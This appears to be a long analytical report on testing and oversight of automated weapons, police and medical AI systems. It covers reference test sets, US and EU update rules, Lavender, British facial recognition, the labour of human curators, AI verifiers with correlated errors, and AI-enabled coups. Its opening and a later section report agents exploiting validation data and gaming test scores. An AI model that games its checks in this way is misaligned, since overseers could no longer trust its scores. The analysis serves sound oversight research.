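Capable language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. A simple image classifier cannot, because it performs the same calculation on every photograph, so the risk at the checkpoints comes from the agent that builds it. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, agents exploited the validation data when they had access to it and were told to maximise the score at all costs.

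A fixed, known reference set is especially vulnerable because anything an agent learns about it stays useful until the curators replace it. If an agent learned which 2,000 photographs were in the set, every later score would be suspect. A fresh sample of live work gives better protection because those photographs did not exist when the agent built the candidate.

A version may score higher on the frozen set than on fresh photographs because the agent has exploited the set or because traffic has changed. To tell the two apart, the curators would need a reserve of photographs from the original collection that they had never used at the gate. Suppose a version scores 90% on 1,000 photographs in regular use and 84% on 1,000 in reserve. A change in traffic cannot explain the gap, because both groups come from the same period, and at about four standard errors the gap is too large to be chance.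 Overfitting or a leak would be the likely cause. Someone other than the agent would have to control access to the reserve, though this would not protect against a dishonest curator.

### From code to cameras

None of these studies had an agent retrain an image classifier for months. Their results apply most directly to the ordinary code around the classifier, where errors can ruin a good model. A reordered list of vehicle types or a faulty configuration file is the sort of damage that agents cause while working on other tasks.

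A fault in a program stays until someone removes it, but a classifier retrained from scratch on correctly labelled photographs does not inherit faults from last week's version. Errors could still compound if each week's training started from the previous version, or if the system used its own past decisions as labels.

Correct answers were also easier to obtain in the software experiments. Each new task came with new hidden tests, most of which developers had already written for the original project. At the checkpoints, people would have to collect and label photographs of every new disguise. The software tests also rarely went out of date. Pan and colleagues had to retire old tests because of a later change in only six of their 100 sequences. Studies of code may therefore overstate how quickly a classifier's errors would build up, and they probably understate how much human checking the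 classifier would need.

### Are stronger models closing the gap?

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and they have improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 28% of Cuadron and Gupta's chains without a failure or regression at any step. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 56% four months later. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, the share of requests with a mistake fell from about 6% to about 3%. Chen and colleagues also found that a provider's newer models always scored higher than its older ones.

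That is still far from a year of unattended work. An agent with a 3% chance of making a mistake each week would have about a 22% chance of getting through 52 weeks without a mistake. To raise that chance to 95%, the weekly mistake rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly thirty times lower. This would take about 20 months if the rate kept halving every four months, but two models from one company are weak evidence for such a forecast.

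A gate eases the requirement. If it caught nine in ten mistakes, today's best model would have about an 86% chance of going a year without an undetected mistake. This assumes that the tests cover what goes wrong and that the agent's mistakes are unintentional. An agent that tried to maximize its test score might get better at finding gaps in the tests as its skills improved.

The best models also make better use of an outside check. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 60% of the newly failing tests after one message that verification had failed, and 30% without it. Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 36% after the same message. Opus 5.5's own reviews could not replace the message, because none of the ten models could reliably tell correct work from incorrect work.

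## How are updates to weapons, police systems and medical devices tested in practice?

The most explicit rules for software that changes after approval apply to medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it significantly changes a device, unless a predetermined change control plan covers the change. These plans implement the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2019 proposal for updates under an agreed protocol. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides a plan into three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects.

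Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia and expects to retrain it every year. Its description of planned changes might include reducing missed cases and supporting another make of scanner. The FDA prefers a short list of specific changes that the company can test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. Retraining the software to look for cancer would need a new application. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding such cases (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

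The method, which the FDA calls the modification protocol, covers data, retraining, performance and updates. The company explains how it will collect new X-rays, how experts will establish the correct diagnosis, and how it will keep the test images separate from the training images. It states which parts of the model may change and what will prompt a change. It sets the performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance, and a version that fails the criteria does not go into use. It also explains how it will release new versions, inform users and monitor results in hospitals. Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications* notes that the final guidance added a section on version control and maintenance, which any rollback depends on.

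A regulator approves this gate before any candidate exists, so the manufacturer cannot lower the standard after a disappointing result. The assessment of effects must consider the planned changes together as well as individually, which addresses creep, at least on paper. But the manufacturer keeps the test images, runs the tests and decides whether a version has passed. The FDA has reviewed the method but does not review each update before release. The guidance also sets no minimum number of test cases for all devices, so how strict the gate is depends on what the manufacturer proposes and the reviewers accept.

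The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### What triggers a retest of an American weapon?

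The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive bans neither kind, but both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023) notes in his annotated copy that this phrase has not changed since 2012.

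A new weapon goes through an initial operational test, in which troops try it under realistic conditions. After that, any change must undergo "appropriate" checks to ensure that critical safety features have not got worse. These checks are known as regression testing, the term used in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The 2023 text instead calls for the best methods the department has, with automated tools whenever feasible.

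The directive's more specific rules concern what it calls operating states. A drone might have states such as searching, tracking, attacking and returning. If an update adds a state, testers must examine how the weapon behaves in it. If it changes how the weapon can move between states, the whole weapon may need another operational test. These rules suit conventional software, whose programmers know which states they have added. But a retrained classifier can mistake a bus for a tank even if no state or transition has changed. Such an update falls only under the general duty to test changes, and officials decide how much testing is appropriate.

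The directive also requires tests, before a weapon enters service, to show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour and that its algorithms can take in new data rapidly. The painted vehicles in Ukraine show why this speed is needed. But the directive sets no accuracy figure, no minimum number of test cases and no rule about who keeps the test data, so a service can satisfy it with only a cursory test of each update.

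Some updates also need approval from senior officials. Three of them must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. They must review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. Because the comparison is with the approved weapon rather than the most recent version, the rule can in principle catch small changes that add up to a substantial one, as long as somebody keeps track of the total. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, input data and use, but leaves the design of that monitoring to others.

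The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to weapons that defend bases and vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision, although those still need testing. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' control over the use of force. No revised text appears to have become public by early December.

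The memorandum directs agencies to remove barriers to rapid use of AI, but it also requires rigorous testing. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods covering both the purchase and upkeep of high-security AI systems. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify a system on which the armed forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval, so a contractor could not quietly send a retrained model to a fleet of drones. The rule would not settle whether officials must approve each weekly version or could approve automatic retraining once and leave it running.

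### Who does the testing?

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets the standards for testing changes after the initial operational test and for collecting data once a weapon is in service. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46, saying some of its work was redundant.

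The office was already responsible for far more weapons than it could examine closely. In fiscal 2024, it received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of programmes that skip some of the usual purchasing steps to enter service faster. By February 2026, its oversight list held 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress (Defense News, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The armed services still test the other 95 or so, but without the independent office's oversight. An earlier GAO report, from December 2025, found that Pentagon test policies did not fully follow leading practices such as testing repeatedly during development and involving testers early.

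New organisations are taking on part of the testing. In September 2026, Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command that would unite the military's scattered drone programmes. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command is due to begin operating by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects a small Pentagon office for unmanned systems to handle development testing, and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

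Testers who work beside the drone crews may find faults sooner and understand them better than a distant office would. But a commander responsible for both fielding and testing a weapon has an incentive to pass it that an independent office does not, because a failed test delays the commander's own programme.

A memorandum on weapons against drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, shows how rules can shift the burden of proof. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the department's announcement. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that commanders must weigh the risk of delay, that officials must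 reuse earlier test results for comparable requests, and that anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported.)

Reusing test results makes sense for hardware, because a net launcher that worked safely at one base will probably work safely at another. A classifier's results depend on its version and on what the cameras see, so a test at a desert base in July is weak evidence of how it will perform at a coastal base in January. Whether anyone tests a retrained version depends on whether retraining counts as a material change, and officials are under pressure to say it doesn't.

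The Pentagon's rules for writing software are stricter about checking AI-generated code. Under guidance in force since September 2026, programmers must treat such code, including automated tests, as unverified, and a person must review and approve AI-made changes to safety-critical functions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to produce or test software. The human review requirement fits the finding that agents' own reviews rarely separate good work from bad, but it takes qualified people to read each change.

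Those people are scarce. In October 2026, the GAO published a survey of officials running ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of ten authorised posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable percentage, and some were at an early stage. Still, officials who do not know whether monitoring will happen have probably not yet arranged for anyone to collect and verify live cases.

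In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees systems that act with less human involvement, with AI starting actions while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

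Outside the United States, the most widely accepted rule is Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. It requires member states to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review modified weapons too. Article 36 does not require an accuracy test, and each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish them. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, although US Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service modifies an autonomous weapon.

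### What did a check of a few hundred names establish?

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so its testing rules may not cover a program that just gives analysts a list of names, even if the analysts pass those names to people who drop bombs. The best-known account of such a program comes from Israel.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand. The army approved its wide use after the check found that it had identified membership correctly in about 90% of cases. From then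 on, officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army disputed this description, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the sample or the orders, so the analysis below relies on the officers' account of the check.

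Suppose the staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct. If the sample was random and the checkers' answers were right, the accuracy of the whole list was probably between 86% and 93%. In a list of 37,000 names, that means roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people were wrongly marked. The sample was large enough to show that there would be thousands of errors, and checking ten times as many names would only have made the estimate more precise. To support a claim of 99% accuracy, the staff would have had to find no errors in about 300 names. By this account, the check revealed the error rate, and the army decided that 10% was acceptable.

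A sample of this size is much less informative about particular groups. The officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants. If 15 of the 300 names belonged to such people and the system was wrong about every one, it could still have scored 90% overall. Fifteen cases would be enough to reveal such a complete failure, but only if the staff counted that group separately.

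The result also applies only to the threshold in use at the time. The officers said the number of people marked changed with how broadly the army defined an operative. Suppose Lavender had marked 20,000 people with 90% accuracy, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 more, with only 70% correctly identified. Errors would rise from 2,000 to 7,100, and overall accuracy would fall to 81%. The original sample could not have shown this, because it contained none of the added names.

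Even with perfect sampling, the result depends on how the checkers established the right answer. A curator can confirm that a photograph shows a bus by looking at it, but an analyst judging whether a man belongs to Hamas may use the same intercepted calls and broad definition as the system, so both can make the same mistake. One officer told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers. Membership also doesn't make someone a lawful target, and a fighter identified by his phone last month may since have given it to his brother. The sample measured how often the system agreed with analysts about membership, not how often the strikes hit the right person.

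The labour was small. Going through 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. Verifying a sample of 300 names would take only 300 hours, even at an hour per name.

### How do British police test live facial recognition?

British police use live facial recognition to look for people on a watchlist. A camera scans the faces of passers-by, and software scores how similar each face is to those on the watchlist. If a score reaches a threshold, an officer receives an alert and decides whether to stop the person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

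Independent tests of police facial recognition began partly because the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully. One reason for the ruling was that the force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The force could not rely on details of the training data because the developer had kept them confidential.

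South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police both used facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC, and they then had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test it. About 400 volunteers walked past the cameras in street conditions. The laboratory reported in 2023 that, at a match threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist. With 10,000 names on the list, about one passer-by in 6,000 caused a false alert. With 1,000 names, it was one in 60,000, because each extra name is another chance of a mistaken match.

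Even at these low rates, software that compares 100,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people makes about 17 false alerts. If 20 of the passers-by are on the watchlist, it finds about 18 of them, so roughly half of all alerts concern the wrong person. The threshold setting and the length of the watchlist are therefore as much a part of the system as the algorithm, and police can change either without a new version of the software.

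The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a setting of 0.6, but at lower settings the system produced more false alerts for Black volunteers. The Metropolitan Police now uses 0.64, at which the system produced no false alerts for any of the volunteers. This is good evidence that false alerts are rare, but it does little to show that they are equally rare for every group. If 100 people from one group pass a camera without a false alert, the true rate for that group could still be as high as 3%.

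Street use gives larger samples. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned by facial recognition cameras, and eight of the ten concerned Black people. If Black people made up a third of those scanned, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about once in 300 such years; if they made up half, about once in 18. Interpreting the result therefore depends on the ethnic mix of the crowds, which the alert count does not include. The figures also leave out wanted people whom the cameras missed, since no officer stops them.

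Police also search a national database of custody photographs for faces from crime footage. In December 2025, the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the algorithm behind those searches. At one setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Guardian reported that police leaders had raised the threshold for a match in response to the bias, but reversed this a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

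The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm, which it said had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests, and planned operational tests for 2026. It is right to test the new algorithm first, because its performance can't be inferred from the old one's results. Changing the threshold also changes the error rates, but the police were able to decide for themselves to reverse that change.

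### Who holds the test, and who can stop the system?

The table compares the four cases. The Lavender column follows the officers' account, which the army disputes.

| | US medical devices | US autonomous weapons | Lavender | British police facial recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the reference data | The manufacturer | Not specified in the directive | Army intelligence | The NPL for its tests, police forces for street results |
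| Independent of the developer? | No, but the FDA reviews the method | Partly, for weapons that the operational test office oversees | No | Yes for the NPL tests |
| What triggers a retest | Each change in the plan | Any change after the initial operational test, with senior review if it is substantial | No fixed trigger reported | A decision by the police or the Home Office |
| Who can stop deployment | The manufacturer or the FDA | Senior approvers before fielding, commanders afterwards | Army commanders | Chief constables, the data protection regulator or a court |

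The British tests are the only ones in which an outside laboratory holds the reference data, and they have no fixed schedule. The FDA's rules clearly define what triggers each test, but the company keeps the reference data. Buyers can have trouble obtaining either the data or regular measurements. A GAO review of federal AI purchases lists data rights and performance monitoring as long-standing problems, along with the concern that models may degrade over time.

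The power to stop a system is also a weaker safeguard if the same organisation can waive the rules. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches or seizures. In 2026, it gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement of its AI policy, including bans on particular uses, within the limits of law and government-wide policy. The officer must consult others and record the reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The South Wales case went differently because the person who objected, Ed Bridges, did not work for the police and could take them to court.

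## Can a small trusted group keep automated force reliable?

The checkpoint force has five curators and 2,000 photographs. A larger force, with many kinds of sensor and weapon, would need far more verified examples. Plausible changes to a few assumptions about labour move the number of people needed from two to several hundred.

### A labour budget

Suppose two people label every item independently and each spends three minutes on it, because battlefield images are harder to judge than lorries in daylight. Each item then takes six minutes of work, so 1,800 hours, or one full-time job for a year, is enough to label 18,000 items. Under Renggli and colleagues' method, a gate that reveals 32 verdicts needs 6,279 items at a tolerance of five percentage points and about 157,000 at one point. Labelling takes about 630 hours for the smaller set and about 15,700 hours, or nearly nine years of one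 person's work, for the larger.

A single reference set guarantees only average performance across conditions. Getting the same guarantee separately for night, snow, thermal cameras and so on requires a set for each. With 20 such conditions, the number of items rises from 6,279 to about 126,000, which would take seven full-time workers to verify.

That covers one task, such as classifying vehicles. Matching faces, reading number plates, recognising weapons and telling a surrendering soldier from a fighting one would each need their own sets. The sets also go out of date. If they are replaced more frequently, the work grows more slowly than the number of replacements, because a set used for fewer verdicts can be smaller. With 32 updates a year, a set that lasts three months is used for eight verdicts and needs about 2,950 items. One that lasts a month is used for about three and needs about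 2,260. The table shows the number of full-time curators needed for 20 conditions at a five-point tolerance.

| Separate tasks | New sets every year | New sets every three months | New sets every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 13 | 30 |
| 5 | 35 | 66 | 150 |
| 20 | 140 | 262 | 602 |

A dozen people can keep an automated force reliable at one task if they replace the reference sets for that task about every four months. Hundreds are needed if the force has many tasks and conditions change quickly, for example when an enemy keeps repainting its vehicles.

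The number of curators depends just as much on the required accuracy, so a ruler who accepts more errors needs fewer of them. A one-point tolerance multiplies every figure in the table by 25, so even a single task with yearly sets would take 174 people. A ten-point tolerance divides the figures by four, and the same task takes fewer than two. The table also assumes 99.99% reliability over the whole series of verdicts. A one-off measurement to within five points at 95% confidence needs only 400 items per condition, and a round of 20 conditions takes one person less than half a year.

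The time per item is the least certain assumption. Renggli and colleagues allow one labeller two seconds per item, which is 180 times faster than the budget above. At that rate, one person could label all 157,000 items in about 87 hours. Two seconds may be enough to tell a lorry from a bus. But if each item is a past stop or strike that two investigators each study for an hour, the figures in the table grow twentyfold, and one task with yearly sets needs 140 people.

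Curators also have to know what to collect. Renggli and colleagues report that even experienced engineers at large technology companies sometimes did not know how to build a test set for a given level of reliability. Their software now calculates how large the test set must be, but someone still has to decide which 20 conditions matter.

### Can AI do most of the verifying?

People have fewer items to label if an AI verifier labels most of them and people check a sample. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to correct the verifier's estimate. Suppose the verifier checks the system's answers on all 10,000 of a week's checkpoint photographs and estimates its accuracy at 92%. People label 200 of the photographs, drawn at random, and find that the verifier's estimate for those 200 is two percentage points too high. The corrected estimate for the week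 is 92 − 2 = 90%.

Let s be 1 when the system is really right about a photograph and 0 when it is wrong, and let v be the verifier's mark for the same photograph. If the verifier marks N photographs and people label n others, the variance of the estimate is

Var(v)/N + Var(v − s)/n.

The first term is small because the verifier's marks take little effort to produce, so N can be large. The second term is small if the verifier's marks seldom differ from people's. Suppose the verifier is right on 98% of photographs and repeats the system's mistakes on the other 2%. The standard error is then about one point. People working alone would have to label about 850 photographs to match it, so the verifier saves about three-quarters of the labour.

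Savings that large require a verifier much better than the system it checks. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the verifier is no more accurate than the system, no correction of this kind can save more than half the human labels. In the paper's experiments with exam questions and chat answers, the savings were usually even smaller. If the verifier and the checkpoint system are each right 90% of the time and share half their errors, people must still label 80% as many photographs as before.

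Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. A force that had a much better model would use it at the checkpoints, which might leave no much stronger model to judge it. Drones might be an exception, because a drone has to run its model on a small onboard chip, and a far larger model in a data centre could check its answers afterwards. If the saving carried over to the gate, one task with yearly sets might take two people instead of seven.

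A verifier's mistakes, like the wrong labels for cash vans, can make the better of two versions score lower, even if the verifier usually agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues prove that in yes-or-no tasks the verifier reverses the whole ranking if every candidate is right wherever the verifier is right. The candidates then differ only where the verifier is wrong, so each extra correct answer counts as a mistake. An old verifier that doesn't recognise a new paint scheme would therefore lower a candidate's score for learning it.

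The opposite bias appears when the system is weaker than the verifier. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the strongest models from several companies to grade others, and found that each overrated the models less accurate than itself. When grader and model made the same mistake, the grader marked it as correct. The size of the bias depends on which model is being graded, so the verifier's marks have to be corrected against people's answers separately for each candidate.

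### Why a panel of verifiers is worth less than its size

Using several verifiers does little to overcome these biases if the verifiers make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 language models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

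Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models that judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as

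n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation here was 0.56, so the three were worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Some of the overlap may come from faulty reference answers, because three good judges would all appear to fail an item whose recorded answer was wrong.

Hossain and colleagues also tried a more varied panel, adding five small open models to six leading ones. This raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than the larger panel, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. They recommend using a small trusted set of examples to find shared errors and choose the voting rule, which again requires curators.

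A different kind of verifier may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made largely the same mistakes, so combining them gained little. These judges all graded text, and image classifiers might share fewer mistakes. But a verifier trained on the same vehicle register as the checkpoint system would learn the same wrong labels for cash vans.

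How people choose their sample determines whether they can find such errors. In the 98% verifier example, the system makes 1,000 errors a week and the verifier misses 200 of them. If people look only at photographs where the system and the verifier disagree, they will never see those 200. A random sample of 200 photographs will contain about four of them. That is enough to correct the average, but if all 200 missed errors are repainted vans, four may be too few for anyone to notice the pattern.

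People also become less careful when they mostly confirm a machine's answers. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output, and short deadlines together turn supervision of autonomous weapons into rubber-stamping. A curator who approves thousands of AI labels could slip into the same habit, although reviewing photographs is less urgent.

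The human-scored part of the test can also become very small. In the experiments in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 test cases, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper calls this "a real weakness", because its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with another model.

### What correct labels leave out

Curators can check whether the software gives the answers they would give, but a force also needs other kinds of knowledge, starting with local conditions. A curator in the capital can recognise a pickup truck but may not know that farmers in one valley carry rifles, or that a long line of cars on a Saturday is probably a wedding. A ruler who picks curators for their loyalty may end up with people from similar backgrounds who miss the same things. If two labellers each get 5% of images wrong and their errors are independent,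 both are wrong on 0.25% of images. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 2.6%, about ten times as many. When both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so no disagreement reveals the error.

Labels also don't identify the cause of a fault. A fall from 90% to 80% could come from a bad update, a reordered list of vehicle types or mud on the cameras. Finding the cause takes engineers or AI agents that understand the whole system, and the outages at Cloudflare and Amazon show that it can take hours even with experts at hand. Some repairs, such as cleaning a muddy lens, also require someone to travel to the site.

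The force may also carry out a bad order accurately. Suppose its commander orders the software to stop every delivery van that leaves the main road, believing that smugglers use side roads. Even if the classifier is right about every van, the force will stop hundreds of drivers taking a short cut. The curators have no reason to notice, because nobody has asked them whether the rule makes sense.

People who do notice a problem may be afraid to report it. Suppose the system rolls back when it gets 172 or fewer of the weekly 200 photographs right, and somebody must then explain the failure to the ruler. In a week with 171 correct answers, a frightened curator can avoid the rollback by re-marking the answers for two blurred photographs as correct. The ruler cannot distinguish the resulting 173 from a score that was marked honestly. The more he punishes bad news, the less he can trust a good score,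 and he may learn of a decline only when the force fails at something he can see for himself.

### What power do the curators hold?

Five people whose answers decide which software runs a country's weapons would not have a veto over its ruler, because the version already in service would keep running even if they refused to certify new versions or stopped supplying labels. If the repainted vehicles' share of traffic in the earlier example grew by one percentage point each week, that version's accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point a week and would still be 85% after ten weeks.

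Soldiers who refuse an order can stop an operation the same day. Forethought cites South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented a worse outcome. A strike by the curators of an automated force's reference sets would have taken effect far too late. It would matter more to a ruler who had to hold a country for years, or who was fighting an enemy that changed disguises every few weeks.

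Curators could instead corrupt the reference set. In a set of 2,000 photographs, 20 altered answers can move a score by one percentage point, enough to pass a candidate that should fail or block a good one. This is harder to notice than a strike. But the gate can only accept or reject candidates that the training program produces, so curators who wanted the weapons to behave in a particular new way would also need influence over training.

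A ruler can reduce this leverage by copying the set and running the gate without the people who made it, although the copy immediately starts to go out of date. He can also divide the work among groups that do not know each other, or rotate staff between posts. Dividing and rotating the work make each person less important but involve more people, so a ruler who trusts few people may have to employ more of them. If a second pair of curators labels every item again, the labour budget doubles. Rotation lets more people see the set, and any of them could leak it.

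Technical controls can replace some of this mutual supervision. A digital signature can prove that the data haven't changed since the day of signing. It depends on a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the entire file. If somebody later changes even one label, the fingerprint no longer matches the one that the key holder signed. An access log, as long as nobody can edit it, shows which accounts opened or changed the set. Two-person approval shows that two accounts agreed to a change.

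The records cannot prove the answers were right on that day. The entries listing the 60 cash vans as delivery vans would have a valid signature, a clean log and two approvals. The records also cannot show whether someone left out photographs, or whether the second approver looked at the images or felt free to object.

Who benefits from these controls depends on who appoints the approvers. Two-person approval restrains the ruler if one of the approvers answers to a legislature or a court, but protects him from his curators if he appoints both. Forethought proposes requiring several parties to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, limiting by law how much autonomous force one person can command, and having outside bodies oversee logs of how governments use AI.

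### How many people does automated force need?

In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could free a ruler from needing many people's cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could build an army and police force of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty and put down uprisings. A group outside the state might even build such a force from scratch.

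Similar arguments apply to government offices as well as weapons. LawAI, a research institute, suggests that AI could act as a "cognitive proxy" throughout the US executive branch, applying a president's preferences to decisions that officials now make. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) observes that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, takes the opposing view. In *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, published in War on the Rocks in February 2024, he argues that automation moves soldiers to other jobs more often than it removes them. In June 2022 he travelled with a Ukrainian unit that wanted to fly one autonomous camera drone over Russian positions. Eight people, including an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to protect them,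 drove into no-man's-land in a convoy, set up communications and held their position for several hours. Others had already surveyed the radio signals along the route, and image analysts were needed to study the pictures.

Watling also considers a robot machine gun in an infantry squad of 12. The robot shoots better than a person, but someone must stay with it because robots judge context badly. He had seen them keep firing at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate. That person needs a companion in case of injury, and the rest of the squad must still climb into buildings and handle prisoners. If the robots are grouped in one unit, two people can supervise a platoon's anti-tank missiles. But the unit needs mechanics, recovery vehicles for robots too heavy to lift, and software specialists, whom civilian employers also want.

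New machines can create unplanned work. The Reaper, an American drone, needs a crew of two, with three or four crews taking turns on a long mission. It collected so many images and signals that by the 2010s keeping one on station could involve as many as 150 people. Automated analysis has since reduced that number, although Watling says it remains well above what earlier aerial reconnaissance required. The reduction supports the other side's case, since AI is getting better at this kind of analysis.

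Robots have also improved since Watling's journey. According to X-Risk Daily's *Ukraine claims first all-robot military operation, signalling shift toward autonomous warfare* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in May 2026 that Ukrainian forces had captured territory using only robots and drones. The claim covers soldiers at the scene, not operators, mechanics or planners. *Automating the Kill Chain*, an undated blog post, notes that people still control most of Ukraine's combat robots remotely. So robots can keep soldiers out of danger without making an army much smaller.

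The two sides disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Davidson and his co-authors discuss AI far more capable than today's, which could perhaps diagnose faults and direct robots to repair other robots. Watling describes equipment that gets stuck in soft ground and armies facing an enemy who jams signals and shoots back. A camera at a domestic checkpoint has mains power, and repair crews can reach it by paved road, so policing a population that cannot fight back may take fewer people per machine than fighting a war.

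The workforce behind a robot army may be large but still a small part of the population. In a comment on the forum GreaterWrong, one writer guesses that such an army would take as many programmers as Microsoft employs and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing, about 270,000 people. That is 0.22% of the Americans fit for military service, or 0.44% if maintenance doubles the number. The estimate is rough, since it rests on two companies' headcounts, but if it is right, a ruler could depend on hundreds of thousands of people and still ignore more than 99% of the country.

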